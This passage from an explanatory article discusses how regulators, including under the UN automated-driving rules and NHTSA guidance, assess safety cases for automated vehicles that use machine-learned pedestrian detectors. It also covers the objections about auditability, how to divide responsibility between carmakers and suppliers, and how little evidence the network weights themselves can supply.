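The claims about the data and the trained network would therefore still hold, but the claim that the car brakes for pedestrians would not. To repair the argument, a manufacturer would replace the assumption with a claim that faults are rare enough, and support it with hardware analysis, code reviews and tests. Most of that evidence would come from work done under ISO 26262. A safety case therefore needs evidence about faults even if it does not depend on how engineers classify a defect.

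### What regulators ask for

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires authorities to audit a manufacturer's work on both functional and operational safety, which correspond closely to the subjects of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The regulation keeps the two categories, but one authority examines both for the same approval.

The new UN rules for automated driving systems rely more heavily on the safety case. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries with other systems, such as the United States. The rules do not cover automatic emergency braking (AEB), because the driver remains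 in charge.

The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and that their simulators are credible. They must also record safety-relevant data and report on performance after release. The safety case must demonstrate that the system can perform the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise describes an evidence-based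 argument in place of a single performance threshold.

Governments are still working out how to apply this. In the autumn of 2026, delegations submitted several papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end models need their own provisions, because it is hard to trace their decisions and reconstruct accidents. The Netherlands suggested auditing how companies manage AI, including their data, training and change control, alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to reapprove every model update. This would leave much of the checking of retrained networks to the company's own processes.

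In July 2026, the US regulator NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its guidance for automated driving, with comments accepted until July 2027. The updated guidance will be voluntary, and one of its proposed chapters covers the safety case.

### Objections and replies

A single argument can be harder to audit because, as with ISO/PAS 8800, the assessor has to judge the reasoning without a fixed list of methods. SMIRK needed 34 items of evidence for one component in ideal conditions, and the change from 1% to 3% still got through. A robotaxi's safety case would be far larger, and few authorities have people who can judge all of it.

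Defenders can answer that outsiders found the discrepancy because the requirement, the result and the claim were all public and linked. They can add that two separate arguments would not have made it easier to find, and would have raised the question of who checks the boundary between them. This reply is good for an open research project, but companies rarely publish their safety cases, so in practice it works only if auditors have full access and enough time.

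Suppliers have a more practical objection, that a claim about the whole vehicle is hard to divide among companies. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker can order a chip developed to ASIL B, and the chipmaker can do its part without knowing every road the car will use. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials considered approving a driving system separately from the car. They expected this to bring independent audits and less repeated work, but also requirements that are difficult to split, suppliers who withhold information, and unclear legal responsibility. In a research project by Borg and colleagues, the industrial partners were so reluctant to appear liable that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

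A carmaker and its supplier could divide the work by interface instead of by cause. The carmaker could limit how many times per million hours the detector may lose a pedestrian in the car's path for more than 0.3 seconds, whatever the cause. The supplier could not then reject a complaint by calling the error an insufficiency. But the supplier can promise this only for a known camera, mounting position and set of roads, so the contract has to specify these too. For automated driving, ISO/TS 5083 offers a shared starting point. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* describes the specification as guidance based on top-level safety objectives for levels 3 and 4, from design to the period after deployment.

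The objection about the weights is the hardest to answer, because reorganising an argument does not produce new evidence. SMIRK's claim about its detector rests mainly on tests with simulated images, which reveal little about how it handles real people in low sun. Inspecting the detector's 7.5 million parameters cannot supply the missing evidence. A vehicle-level argument lets a company rely less on the weights, for instance by lowering the car's speed, adding a radar or keeping the brakes on when a detection box disappears. Each of these measures needs its own evidence, and the safety cage shows that a measure against one hazard can make another worse. Monitoring after release can correct a wrong estimate only after cars have driven on the road with it.
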